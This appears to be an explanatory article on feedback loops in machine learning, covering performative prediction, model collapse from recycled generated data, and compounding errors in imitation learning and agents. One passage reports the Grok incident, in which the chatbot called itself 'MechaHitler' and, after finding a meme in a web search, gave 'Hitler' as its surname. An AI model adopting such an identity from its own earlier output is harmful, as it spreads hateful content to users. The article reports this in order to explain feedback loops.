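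Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a lender. Suppose applicants come from two equally large groups. If the lender predicted a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. A higher prediction brings a lower interest rate, so each 10-percentage-point rise in an applicant's predicted chance of repaying raises the actual chance by 2 percentage points.

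| Model | Group A: predicted, actual | Group B: predicted, actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, fitted before any feedback | 70%, 74% | 30%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3%, 76.7% | 16.7%, 23.3% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the prediction for group A from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and on towards 75%. The stable model predicts both groups' repayment rates exactly. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between them, but its average error is lower because the exaggeration pushes both rates further from 50%, where individual outcomes are hardest to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In this example, steering also means that fewer people in group B repay, so "optimal" refers only to the lender's prediction error.

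Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can test for stability by retraining on fresh data and seeing whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how people would respond to every alternative model.

### When retraining converges

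Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Their condition involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. If the model's parameters change by r, the data distribution moves by at most ε·r. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
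- The smoothness β limits how much the data affect the fit. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, by at most β.
- The curvature γ measures how firmly the data pin down the best fit. The slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move away from it.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The loop gain is at most εβ/γ. In the lender example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so this bound is 0.2, which is also the actual gain.

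The proof compares two models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models produced by retraining on the data that θ and φ induce, respectively, and suppose neither retrained model lies at the edge of the allowed range.

1. On φ's data, the slope of the average loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit there.
2. On θ's data the best fit is G(θ), so the slope at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(φ).
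3. The two slopes at G(φ) differ only because the data differ. The data are at most ε times the distance between θ and φ apart, so the slopes differ by at most εβ times that distance.
4. Therefore γ · |G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ εβ · |θ − φ|.

Dividing by γ shows that one retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same fixed point from any starting model.

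Without these conditions, retraining may fail even when the model has little influence. Suppose the loss is y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the model moves the outcome only slightly, to y = 0.01·θ. The loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. From any start except 0, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

The theorem covers the worst case, and a particular system may do better. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records of 18,357 people to simulate a lender. In the simulation, people could change three of their ten recorded features to improve their scores. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Adjusting the model by one small step per round also converged when responses were weak, although none of the settings met the condition under which the paper proves that this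 method converges.

The same paper proves that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. When people respond weakly to the model, a lender therefore gives up little predictive accuracy by using the stable model instead of the optimal one.

### Decisions with a cutoff

The theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, but decisions with a cutoff often break this assumption. Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it used over 40 features of each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the chance of graduating on time, and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. A small change in an estimate could therefore change a pupil's category. Farina and Perdomo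 (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a study of Wisconsin schools that found a jump in the chance of graduating at the cutoff.

Suppose 50% of a group of similar pupils would graduate without extra help and 90% would graduate with it, and the school helps pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 70%. If the model predicts 50%, the school helps them and 90% graduate. After retraining on that year's data, the model predicts 90%, the school withdraws the help, and 50% graduate. The predictions alternate between 50% and 90% forever. No stable model exists, because any prediction below 70% leads to a graduation rate of 90% and any other prediction leads to a rate of 50%.

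Farina and Perdomo proved that, however people respond, some random mixture of models is stable in the sense that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Any no-regret algorithm yields such a mixture. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model, and a no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. After T rounds, a random choice among the T models so far falls short of exact stability by at most the regret divided by T.

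In the school example, retraining on all past years instead of only the latest is such a method. Its yearly predictions are 90%, 70%, 63%, 70%, 66%, 70%, 67%, and they approach 70%. But the graduation rate still jumps between 50% and 90%, so each prediction is wrong by at least 20 points, and they are right only on average. A model that always predicted 50% would be wrong by 40 points every year, but the pupils would always get help and 90% would graduate.

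Methods that try out models on people are also limited by how often a new model can be released. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With their earlier method, getting ten times closer to exact stability can take ten to a hundred times as many releases. Their new algorithm needs roughly d · ln(1/η) releases, where d is the number of parameters and η is the permitted shortfall from stability, so each tenfold improvement adds about the same number of releases. They also prove that no method can do much better when η is small. That many releases might be practical for a credit score with 20 parameters, but not for a neural network with billions.

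The new algorithm produces a mixture of models. If the model's influence is weak and smooth enough for the 2020 theorem to apply, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. If the influence is stronger, a single stable model may exist but be extremely hard to compute.

### A stable signal and a penalty

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can converge even when a model's influence is strong. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video. Let q be the video's quality, which the platform doesn't affect, and let p be the prediction. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so the average watch time m is

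m = a·q + b·p

where a is the strength of the stable signal and b is the strength of the feedback. Hardt then adds regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. For each video, the next prediction p′ minimises

(p′ − m)² + δ·p′²

where δ sets the size of the penalty. The derivative, 2(p′ − m) + 2δp′, is zero when p′ = m/(1+δ). The update rule is therefore

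p(n+1) = (a·q + b·p(n)) / (1+δ)

This loop has a gain of b/(1+δ). Setting p(n+1) equal to p(n) gives the fixed point a·q/(1+δ−b), and retraining converges to it from any starting prediction if b is between −(1+δ) and 1+δ. The table uses a = q = 1 and a starting prediction of 0.

| Feedback b | Penalty δ | Loop gain | First four predictions | Final prediction | Final watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
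| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | no limit | no limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37 | 2 | 4 |

The penalty also damps negative feedback. If drivers crowd onto whichever route a navigation service recommends, b might be −1.5, and the predictions would swing more and more widely. A penalty of 1 would reduce the gain to −0.75, and the swings would die out.

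Damping makes the predictions less accurate. In the last row of the table, the model predicts 2 and people watch for 4. In general, the true figure is 1+δ times the prediction. The platform could double the predictions to make them accurate, but if it also used the doubled figures to decide how prominently to show each video, the gain would return to 1.5.

If the feedback is equally strong for every video, each final prediction is the same multiple of the video's quality, so the ranking stays correct. Suppose instead that one video has a quality of 10 and feedback of 0.2, and another has a quality of 6 and feedback of 0.8. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 12.5 and 30, so the worse video ranks first. With a penalty of 1, they settle at 5.6 and 5.0, which restores the right order.

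If the platform needs only a ranking, it can instead rescale all its predictions after each retraining to keep their overall size constant. Hardt proves that, from almost any starting point, the ranking then converges to the order of quality under any positive feedback that is equally strong for all videos.

Retraining can also correct a bad start without any penalty. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the fixed point is exactly q, so the platform's influence eventually disappears from the predictions. But each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so a platform that retrained every month would need 44 months to remove 99% of the initial error.

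### Reading the feedback from three models

Developers usually don't know b, but Hardt shows that three successive models can reveal it. When one prediction is subtracted from the next, the constant part a·q cancels, so each change is the loop gain times the change before it:

b = (1+δ) · (p(3) − p(2)) / (p(2) − p(1))

In the last row of the table, the first three predictions are 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156. The changes between them are 0.375 and 0.281. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1+δ gives 1.5. The method works even if the loop is diverging, so in principle a developer could detect an unstable loop at the third model. The developer could also calculate the stable point directly instead of retraining until the model reached it.

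Outside drift makes this calculation inaccurate because a·q no longer cancels. Suppose the true feedback is 0.8 with no penalty, and the first two predictions are 1 and 1.8. If the videos then improve by 20% for unrelated reasons, the third prediction is 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.64. The changes are 0.8 and 0.84, and their ratio gives an estimated feedback of 1.05, so a stable loop looks unstable. A fall in quality could make an unstable loop look stable.

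Random variation in the predictions can help to separate the two causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that developers can learn how predictions affect outcomes if they record the predictions and randomise them suitably. This is no longer guaranteed if the prediction is a continuous function of the same features with no randomness, because developers may then be unable to distinguish the prediction's effect from that of the features.

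### Change from inside and outside

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse systems in which the model causes only some of the change. In round t, a share α(t) of the data comes from a source that the model doesn't affect, and the rest responds to the model:

D(t, θ) = (1 − α(t)) · D(θ) + α(t) · P(t)

Including data that the model has not affected weakens the feedback. If such data make up a share α of the training data, the limit on the loop gain becomes (1−α)εβ/γ. A 40% share would reduce a limit of 1.5 to 0.9.

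But if the outside data drift, the stable point moves and the model has to follow it. Steady movement acts like the constant disturbance described earlier, so at a gain of 0.9 the model can end up behind by the distance the stable point moves in ten rounds. Lee and Zrnic prove a corresponding upper bound on the total extra loss, and this bound grows with the total distance the stable point travels.

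They tested this in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people. Retraining did better with a larger share of data from the outside group when that group stayed the same, but worse when the group changed at random every round. Mixing in outside data therefore stabilises retraining most reliably when the outside source is steady.

These models also simplify how people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic distribution map has no memory, so people react to each model as if it were the first. But a borrower may take years to adjust, and this delay can destabilise the loop. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to data that depend on the whole history of models.

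### Whether a stable point is any good

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces never contradict it. Like any stable loop, retraining can settle on a harmful result. In the lender example, group B pays higher interest rates at the stable point, and its repayment rate is 25% instead of the 30% it would have been with neutral predictions. The stable model predicts the 25% rate accurately, even though it caused part of the shortfall.

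As with the hospital predictions described earlier, a school that identifies pupils at risk of dropping out wants to make the prediction wrong by keeping them enrolled. Changing the loss can help, for example by counting dropouts as well as prediction errors, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

Retraining can also settle on a bad model because developers don't see all the outcomes. The theorems above assume that they do, but a lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a lender can therefore keep rejecting most good applicants, even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behavior. In the paper's simplest case, everyone would repay, but the model can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. With full data, the best model treats the groups equally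 and accepts everybody. If the initial model slightly favors a group that makes up 10% of applicants, the lender accepts only that group, and they all repay. Retraining then strengthens the preference as far as the model allows. The lender keeps rejecting the other 90%, so its data never show that they would have repaid too.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to assign each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment rates and train against a pessimistic estimate of the loss within that range. They prove a limit on how far the resulting model can be from the one that full data would give, and the limit tightens when the ranges are narrower or the lender rejects fewer people. In their lending simulations, the method came close to retraining with full data. It depends on the lender having sound reasons for the ranges, because the only range certain to contain the true rate, 0 to 100%,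 gives a much weaker guarantee.

### How strong the feedback is

Farina and Perdomo call the early theorems' restrictions on influence "patently false in practice", citing evidence from medicine, education and online search. The evidence shows that predictions can have large or sudden effects, but a large effect alone doesn't imply a loop gain above 1.

Some of the best measurements come from online rankings. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a study of search advertising in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the second slot's average of 0.0233. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an online experiment in which consistently ranking the top search result lower could shift as much as 66% of its traffic. In an accompanying thought experiment, a website gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, mostly while it ranks first or second,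 and Google can influence about 30% of its incoming traffic.

These figures measure only how much the ranking affects clicks. The loop gain also depends on how much those clicks raise the same item's score in the next model. If the platform fully corrected for position when it trained that model, the ranking could strongly affect clicks while the gain stayed near zero. Finding the gain requires measuring both steps, or using something like Hardt's three-model method while outside conditions hold steady.

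The gain can also change as more people use a system. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a traffic service with millions of users affects the roads more than a small competitor does. Suppose a navigation service's gain is −2 times the share of drivers who follow its advice. If 30% of drivers follow it, the gain is −0.6 and its predictions settle. If 60% do, the gain is −1.2 and the same software overshoots by more each time it retrains.

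## Model output that returns as training data or search results

A generative model can change its own training data more directly than a lender or a navigation service can, because its output can become training data. If this happens repeatedly, the models can lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse.

### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

The simplest example is a model of people's heights that consists of only a mean and a standard deviation. A developer fits this bell curve, or Gaussian, to 100 real measurements, draws 100 artificial heights from it, fits a second model to those, and repeats the process. Every fit is slightly off because 100 samples never match their source exactly. The later models get no real heights to correct these errors, so the loop gain is 1: each generation carries forward the errors it inherits and adds a new random one.

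If real heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the first model's mean is typically off by 0.7 cm. After 100 generations, the typical error is 7 cm.

The spread shrinks because each generation multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a random factor that averages 1 but typically differs from it by about 14%. A 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the variance, so the variance tends to drift down by about 1% per generation and halves in about 70 generations. With 10,000 samples instead of 100, halving takes about 7,000 generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed sample size the variance eventually goes to zero.

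Rare cases vanish much sooner. Suppose a phrase makes up a thousandth of all phrases, and each generation of the model learns from 1,000 phrases that the previous one produced. The phrase has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample, and once it is absent, no later model can produce it. It has a 63% chance of disappearing within three generations and an 84% chance within ten. A phrase ten times as common has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations.

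Limited samples cause all of this. As Hardt notes, a model that perfectly fitted unlimited amounts of its own output would never change. Real models also have errors that more data wouldn't remove, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly or its training may favour some patterns over others.

### The experiment that raised the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to produce a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and continued for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse, although they still learned part of the task.

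Later generations of the model produced more text to which the original would have assigned a high probability, but also more text that the original would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. These runs made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference. In both versions, the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search probably sped up the loss of variety, since even a perfect model using it would write text less varied than its training data.

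### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the heights example, the developer throws away the old data in every generation. If each model instead trains on all the data so far, both the 100 real heights and all the artificial ones, new sampling error affects only half of the second model's data, a third of the third model's, and so on. The expected squared error of the mean then grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 times its initial value. When the old data is thrown away, the error grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, without limit.

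The table extends this calculation to other ways of choosing the data. It gives the expected squared error of the mean, relative to the first model's.

| Training data for each new model | 10th model | 100th model | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| Latest output only, twice as much each time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Latest output plus 10% new real data | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
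| Everything so far, with no new real data | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Everything so far, with 10% real data in each new batch | 1.12 | 0.78 | falls to zero |

In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) also proves for simple models that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or developers keep the old data. But without new real data, keeping the old data doesn't correct the initial error.

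Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for the error to disappear. In their model, each round adds a batch of real and generated samples to a growing pool, and the developer can't tell the two kinds apart. Let r(t) be the share of real samples in batch t, and let w(t) be the batch's share of the whole pool. The fitted Gaussian converges to the true one if and only if

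r(1)·w(1) + r(2)·w(2) + r(3)·w(3) + … = ∞

In other words, the contributions of new real data must add up without limit. With batches of equal size, w(t) falls roughly as 1/t, so any constant share of real data, even 1%, meets the condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t, which is still 11% at round 10,000, meets the condition, but a share of 1/√t, which is down to 1% by then, shrinks too fast.

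In Turgeman and Tirer's model, recovery is certain with any constant share of real data, but it can be extremely slow. This conflicts with some descriptions of collapse, such as Xie and Hu's *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), which states that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible.

| Generated share of each new batch | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
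|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |
| 100% | impossible |

When a high share of the data is generated, the error also rises before it falls. In one example with 90% generated data, it rose by 25%. Being able to identify generated samples would help greatly in such cases. With a million samples, 90 to 95% of them generated, discarding the generated ones would help as much as having about 1,000 times more real data.

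Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a small image generator repeatedly. Image quality rose above the first model's whenever the new batches included real images, but the improvement eventually stopped if the share of generated images was high. The Gaussian theory doesn't predict that stop. When the new batches contained only generated images, quality never improved, but it didn't get steadily worse either.

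When all data is kept, the errors in old generated data stay in the pool. Hardt analyses training only on new real data and the latest model's output, which makes the loop gain equal to the generated share of the data. At a 90% share, the squared error halves every 3.3 rounds, whereas halving it while keeping everything requires 32 times as much data. His calculation assumes unlimited samples, but with limited samples each round adds sampling error, and the total squared error levels off at 5.3 times the first model's, as in the third row of the first table.

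*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) finds the same kind of damping in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. An error from ten generations ago keeps about 12% of its original effect if 10% of each generation's training data is new and real, and about a millionth if half is. But if every generation makes new errors of at least a certain size, the gap between the model and reality never closes. These results apply when each generation's error is small. In a test on artificial data with 10% real samples, the output became more scattered over 20 generations, so collapse doesn't always reduce spread.

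### When keeping the data is not enough

Some systems choose which variables to use before they fit a model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show that recycled labels can spoil this choice. For example, a program with thousands of genes to consider may keep only those most strongly related to the outcome. If an earlier model supplied the outcomes, the program ranks genes by how well they match that model's output, and a relevant gene that it drops can't be used in any later fit.

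Zhang and Chen tested three ranking methods on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. As models relabelled the data over several generations, all three methods increasingly chose different genes from those they chose with real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real labels, so that decline came from the choice of genes.

Accumulating data prevents this only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant genes above the irrelevant ones. Suppose a relevant gene has a correlation of 0.30 with the real outcome and an irrelevant one has 0.25, but their correlations with the pooled labels are 0.20 and 0.22. More data with the same mixture of labels would then make the program more likely to rank the irrelevant gene higher.

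Even when every round of training includes new real data, a model can lose some kinds of output without simple counts revealing it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on small mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing. Afterwards, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers attribute this to random changes in the generated pictures, which push other items across the boundary into the "bag" category and scatter the typical bags.

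### Why outputs that resemble samples amplify less

A model can also add errors to training data by labelling data that people created. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of pictures of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the labels in the training data say "nurse". A model that always chooses the likelier label will label every new picture "nurse". If the training data then doubles in size with these new pictures, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse" makes more mistakes but leaves the share at 67%.

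They call a training method faithful if the resulting model's bias is close to the bias in its training data. Suppose each model exaggerates that bias by at most δ, and a share p of new labels comes from models. If the data's excess bias settles at b, then b = p·(b + δ), so the model's own excess bias, b + δ, is

δ / (1 − p)

This is the earlier formula for a constant disturbance, with p as the loop gain. The total bias is at most 5δ if models supply 80% of new labels, and at most 2δ if they supply half.

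Taori and Hashimoto tested this in three experiments in which they added human and model labels to a growing dataset and retrained the model every round.

| Task and measure | True value in the human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels: share called "dog" | 50% | close to 50% | up 0.8 points |
| Activities mostly showing women: share labelled female | 70% | 90% | 97% |
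| Text by random sampling: toxic share | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Text by beam search: toxic share | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Text by random sampling: quotation marks per output | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Text by beam search: quotation marks per output | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

These figures come from runs in which models supplied 80% of the new labels or text. In the dog experiment, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points over 90 rounds because the dataset kept growing. Retraining therefore made the model more useful but also slightly more biased.

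Gender bias grew much more, but 20 of the 27 percentage points were there before any feedback. The first model exaggerated the bias so strongly that the formula gives a limit above 100%, which places no real bound on the bias. Activities that mostly showed men moved in the opposite direction, towards more male labels.

Feedback also made the toxic text less toxic. The first model already wrote less toxic text than people had, and beam search amplified that difference, so amplifying a bias doesn't always amplify harm. The quotation marks are a sign of repetition, which beam search greatly increased. That increase exceeded the formula's limit, which doesn't apply to beam search because the text beam search produces needn't resemble the training data.

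The dog classifier always gave its best guess, yet it was stable. Taori and Hashimoto think this is because classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, including its random variation, tend to reproduce the proportions of uncertain labels. They used the same tendency to stabilise beam search by training the language model five times as long, which cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, and the share of it that the model had memorised rose from 11% to 25%.

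The experiments assume that people publish everything the model produces and that the model's share of new data stays constant. In practice, people often choose which outputs to post, which could remove errors or favour a particular kind of error.

### Returns through the open web

A model's output can also return to it through a search engine, without any retraining. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X that were later deleted (PinkNews, *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself*, 2025). Days later a user reported that a new version, Grok 4 Heavy, gave its surname as "Hitler" (Tech Edition, *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler*, 2025). xAI said that the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and found the meme about its earlier posts (quoted in Willison, 2025).

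The posts and the later answer are documented. The evidence that a search connected them is xAI's account, which is plausible because the company could examine what its model had looked up. News reports about the surname then added more web pages linking Grok with Hitler, but nobody has shown that these pages made the answer more frequent. xAI soon broke the loop by instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them.

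The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no scientific meaning. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s, in which scanning had joined words from neighbouring columns. It then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

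Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what they knew of each model's training data and inferred that the phrase came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

The return link is also an inference. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspect papers, suggested that an AI model had picked up the phrase and put it into text that fraudsters then reused. That would explain why the phrase became more common in the 2020s, but people copying or mistranslating it could also have caused the increase. The papers would also have to enter later training data to complete the loop.

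Some efforts counter the phrase's spread. A program that checks 130 million articles a week now flags it, one publisher has retracted a paper, and other publishers have issued corrections. Removing every page that contains the phrase from training data would be cruder, because it would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

Machine-translated articles in small-language Wikipedias could form a similar loop. Someone publishes a faulty translation, developers train a translation model on it, and the model repeats the fault in new articles. The risk is greatest where a language has little other text online. If 80% of the new text in a language came from the model and nobody corrected it, the formula above would allow a persistent error to grow fivefold. Taori and Hashimoto note that developers of machine translation have already encountered model output in their training data, which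 supports one link in the loop. The claim that faulty Wikipedia articles then make translation worse is an inference from the mechanism. Testing it would require training the same model with and without those articles. Speakers would weaken the loop if they corrected the articles before developers trained on them.

### Whether any deployed model has collapsed

No deployed frontier model is known to have collapsed. Xie and Hu cite examples of collapse in regression, text generation and image synthesis, but these come from research experiments. Turgeman and Tirer observe that generative models keep improving dramatically, even though developers still train them on uncurated web data.

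Their theory suggests one reason. By the estimate given earlier, about a quarter of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. If new training data contained a similar share, that share would be well below the 50% at which learning starts to slow in the Gaussian model. Developers can also keep older data, filter what they collect, and reject a new model that performs worse than its predecessor.

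Newer models can perform better on average and still do worse on rare cases, such as unusual dialects or little-known facts. To detect such losses, researchers would have to test successive models on the same rare items. To trace a loss to recycled output, they would also need to know what each model was trained on, which OpenAI and many other developers don't disclose in detail.

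## Compounding errors in agents that act, use tools and pass on work

An agent's errors can return to it within minutes, without any retraining, through the files, web pages and messages that its own actions change.

The simplest estimate ignores this. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps and the errors are independent, about 37% of its 100-step runs contain no error, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to give the number of steps H at which an agent with step accuracy p still has a chance s of a flawless run:

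H = ln s / ln p

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of H = 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, H rises to 693 steps. An improvement that is barely noticeable on single questions can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

Real runs can go better than the formula suggests. Errors may cluster in hard tasks. If an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of its 100-step runs contain no errors. Agents can also repair mistakes. Suppose a coding agent breaks a working program on 1% of its steps, and that while the program is broken, failing tests give the agent a 20% chance of fixing it at each step. The program is then broken about 5% of the time, whether the agent has taken 100 steps or 10,000.

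Runs can also go worse because a mistake changes the situation the agent faces at its next step. This is called compounding error. Suppose each error raises the error rate on all later steps by one percentage point, because the agent builds on faulty work. The expected number of errors in 300 steps is then about 19 instead of 3. The chance of a flawless 100-step run is still 37%, since the feedback starts only after the first mistake.

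### Copying an expert

Much of the theory of compounding error comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much harm the program's mistakes can do.

Suppose a driving program picks a different action from the expert's with average probability ε, measured in the situations that the expert's own driving leads to. A run has T steps, and each step costs 1 if the car is off the road and 0 if it isn't. Until its first mistake, the program meets only situations that the expert would have met, so its chance of making that first mistake at any given step averages at most ε. After the mistake it may be somewhere the recordings never show, and in the worst case it loses every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding this up over T steps gives

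extra cost ≤ T · ε · T = εT²

With one mistake per 10,000 steps, the bound is 1 lost step in a run of 100 and 100 lost steps in a run of 1,000. If the program recovered immediately after every mistake, it would lose only 0.01 and 0.1 steps on average. The difference depends on whether the program can get back on the road, and an expert who never leaves the road doesn't demonstrate how to do that.

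### Exponential growth in a stable system

The quadratic bound counts each action as either right or wrong. That works for words or chess moves, but a copied steering angle is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that compounding can be far worse for continuous actions like this.

An imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that is exponentially stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, so that small disturbances die out quickly in either case. This growth is relative to the error that the best learner would make on the expert's recordings. In some such systems, it occurs with any learning method that produces a smooth rule for choosing each action from the current state, with or without random noise of a fixed size.

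The proof uses two hypothetical systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's rule stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the expert.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two machines each have two readings, e and s, and when nobody controls them the readings change at each step as follows:

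Machine A: e(n+1) = 1.2 · e(n) + 0.6 · s(n), s(n+1) = −0.6 · e(n)

Machine B: e(n+1) = −1.2 · e(n) + 0.6 · s(n), s(n+1) = −0.6 · e(n)

Both machines settle at zero if left alone, since their eigenvalues are 0.6 and −0.6. In the recordings, e starts at zero. At each step the expert subtracts 0.6 · s from e, which keeps e at zero, and adds 0.5 · s to s, which halves s. The two machines therefore produce identical recordings.

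A learner that copies these actions removes the link through which s limited e. It must also respond when e isn't zero, and for small errors any smooth response amounts to adding p · e for some number p. Each step then multiplies an error in e by 1.2 + p on machine A and by −1.2 + p on machine B. Machine A is stable only if p is between −2.2 and −0.2, and machine B only if p is between 0.2 and 2.2, so no value of p stabilizes both. If the learner ignores e (p = 0), an error of 0.001 grows past 1 in size in 38 steps on either machine.

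### Chunks, richer policies and wider data

Action chunking, a common technique in robotics, prevents errors from growing exponentially in many systems. The program looks at the situation, plans several actions, and carries them all out before looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth if the system is stable when left alone. The program can't react wrongly to a small deviation during a chunk, and the system's own stability shrinks the deviation.

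In the example with p = 0, an error in e grows to 4.3 times its size over eight steps if the learner reacts at every step, but shrinks to 0.15 times its size if the learner plans all eight actions at once. The error would still grow with chunks of two steps, by a factor of 1.08, but would shrink with chunks of three, by a factor of 0.86. Making corrections less often helps here because the corrections themselves are wrong, whereas the loops in earlier sections became unstable because corrections came too late.

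Many robots meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller already holds the arm at whatever position the program commands.

The exponential result also doesn't cover programs that use memory, jump abruptly between actions, or add randomness that depends on the situation. Diffusion policies, which generate actions the way diffusion models generate images, add this last kind of randomness. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of one of the difficult systems, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary copying, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. But sending no commands, or random ones, eventually led to less error than any learned policy. The errors from these inputs were larger at first, but they stopped growing because the system was stable by itself.

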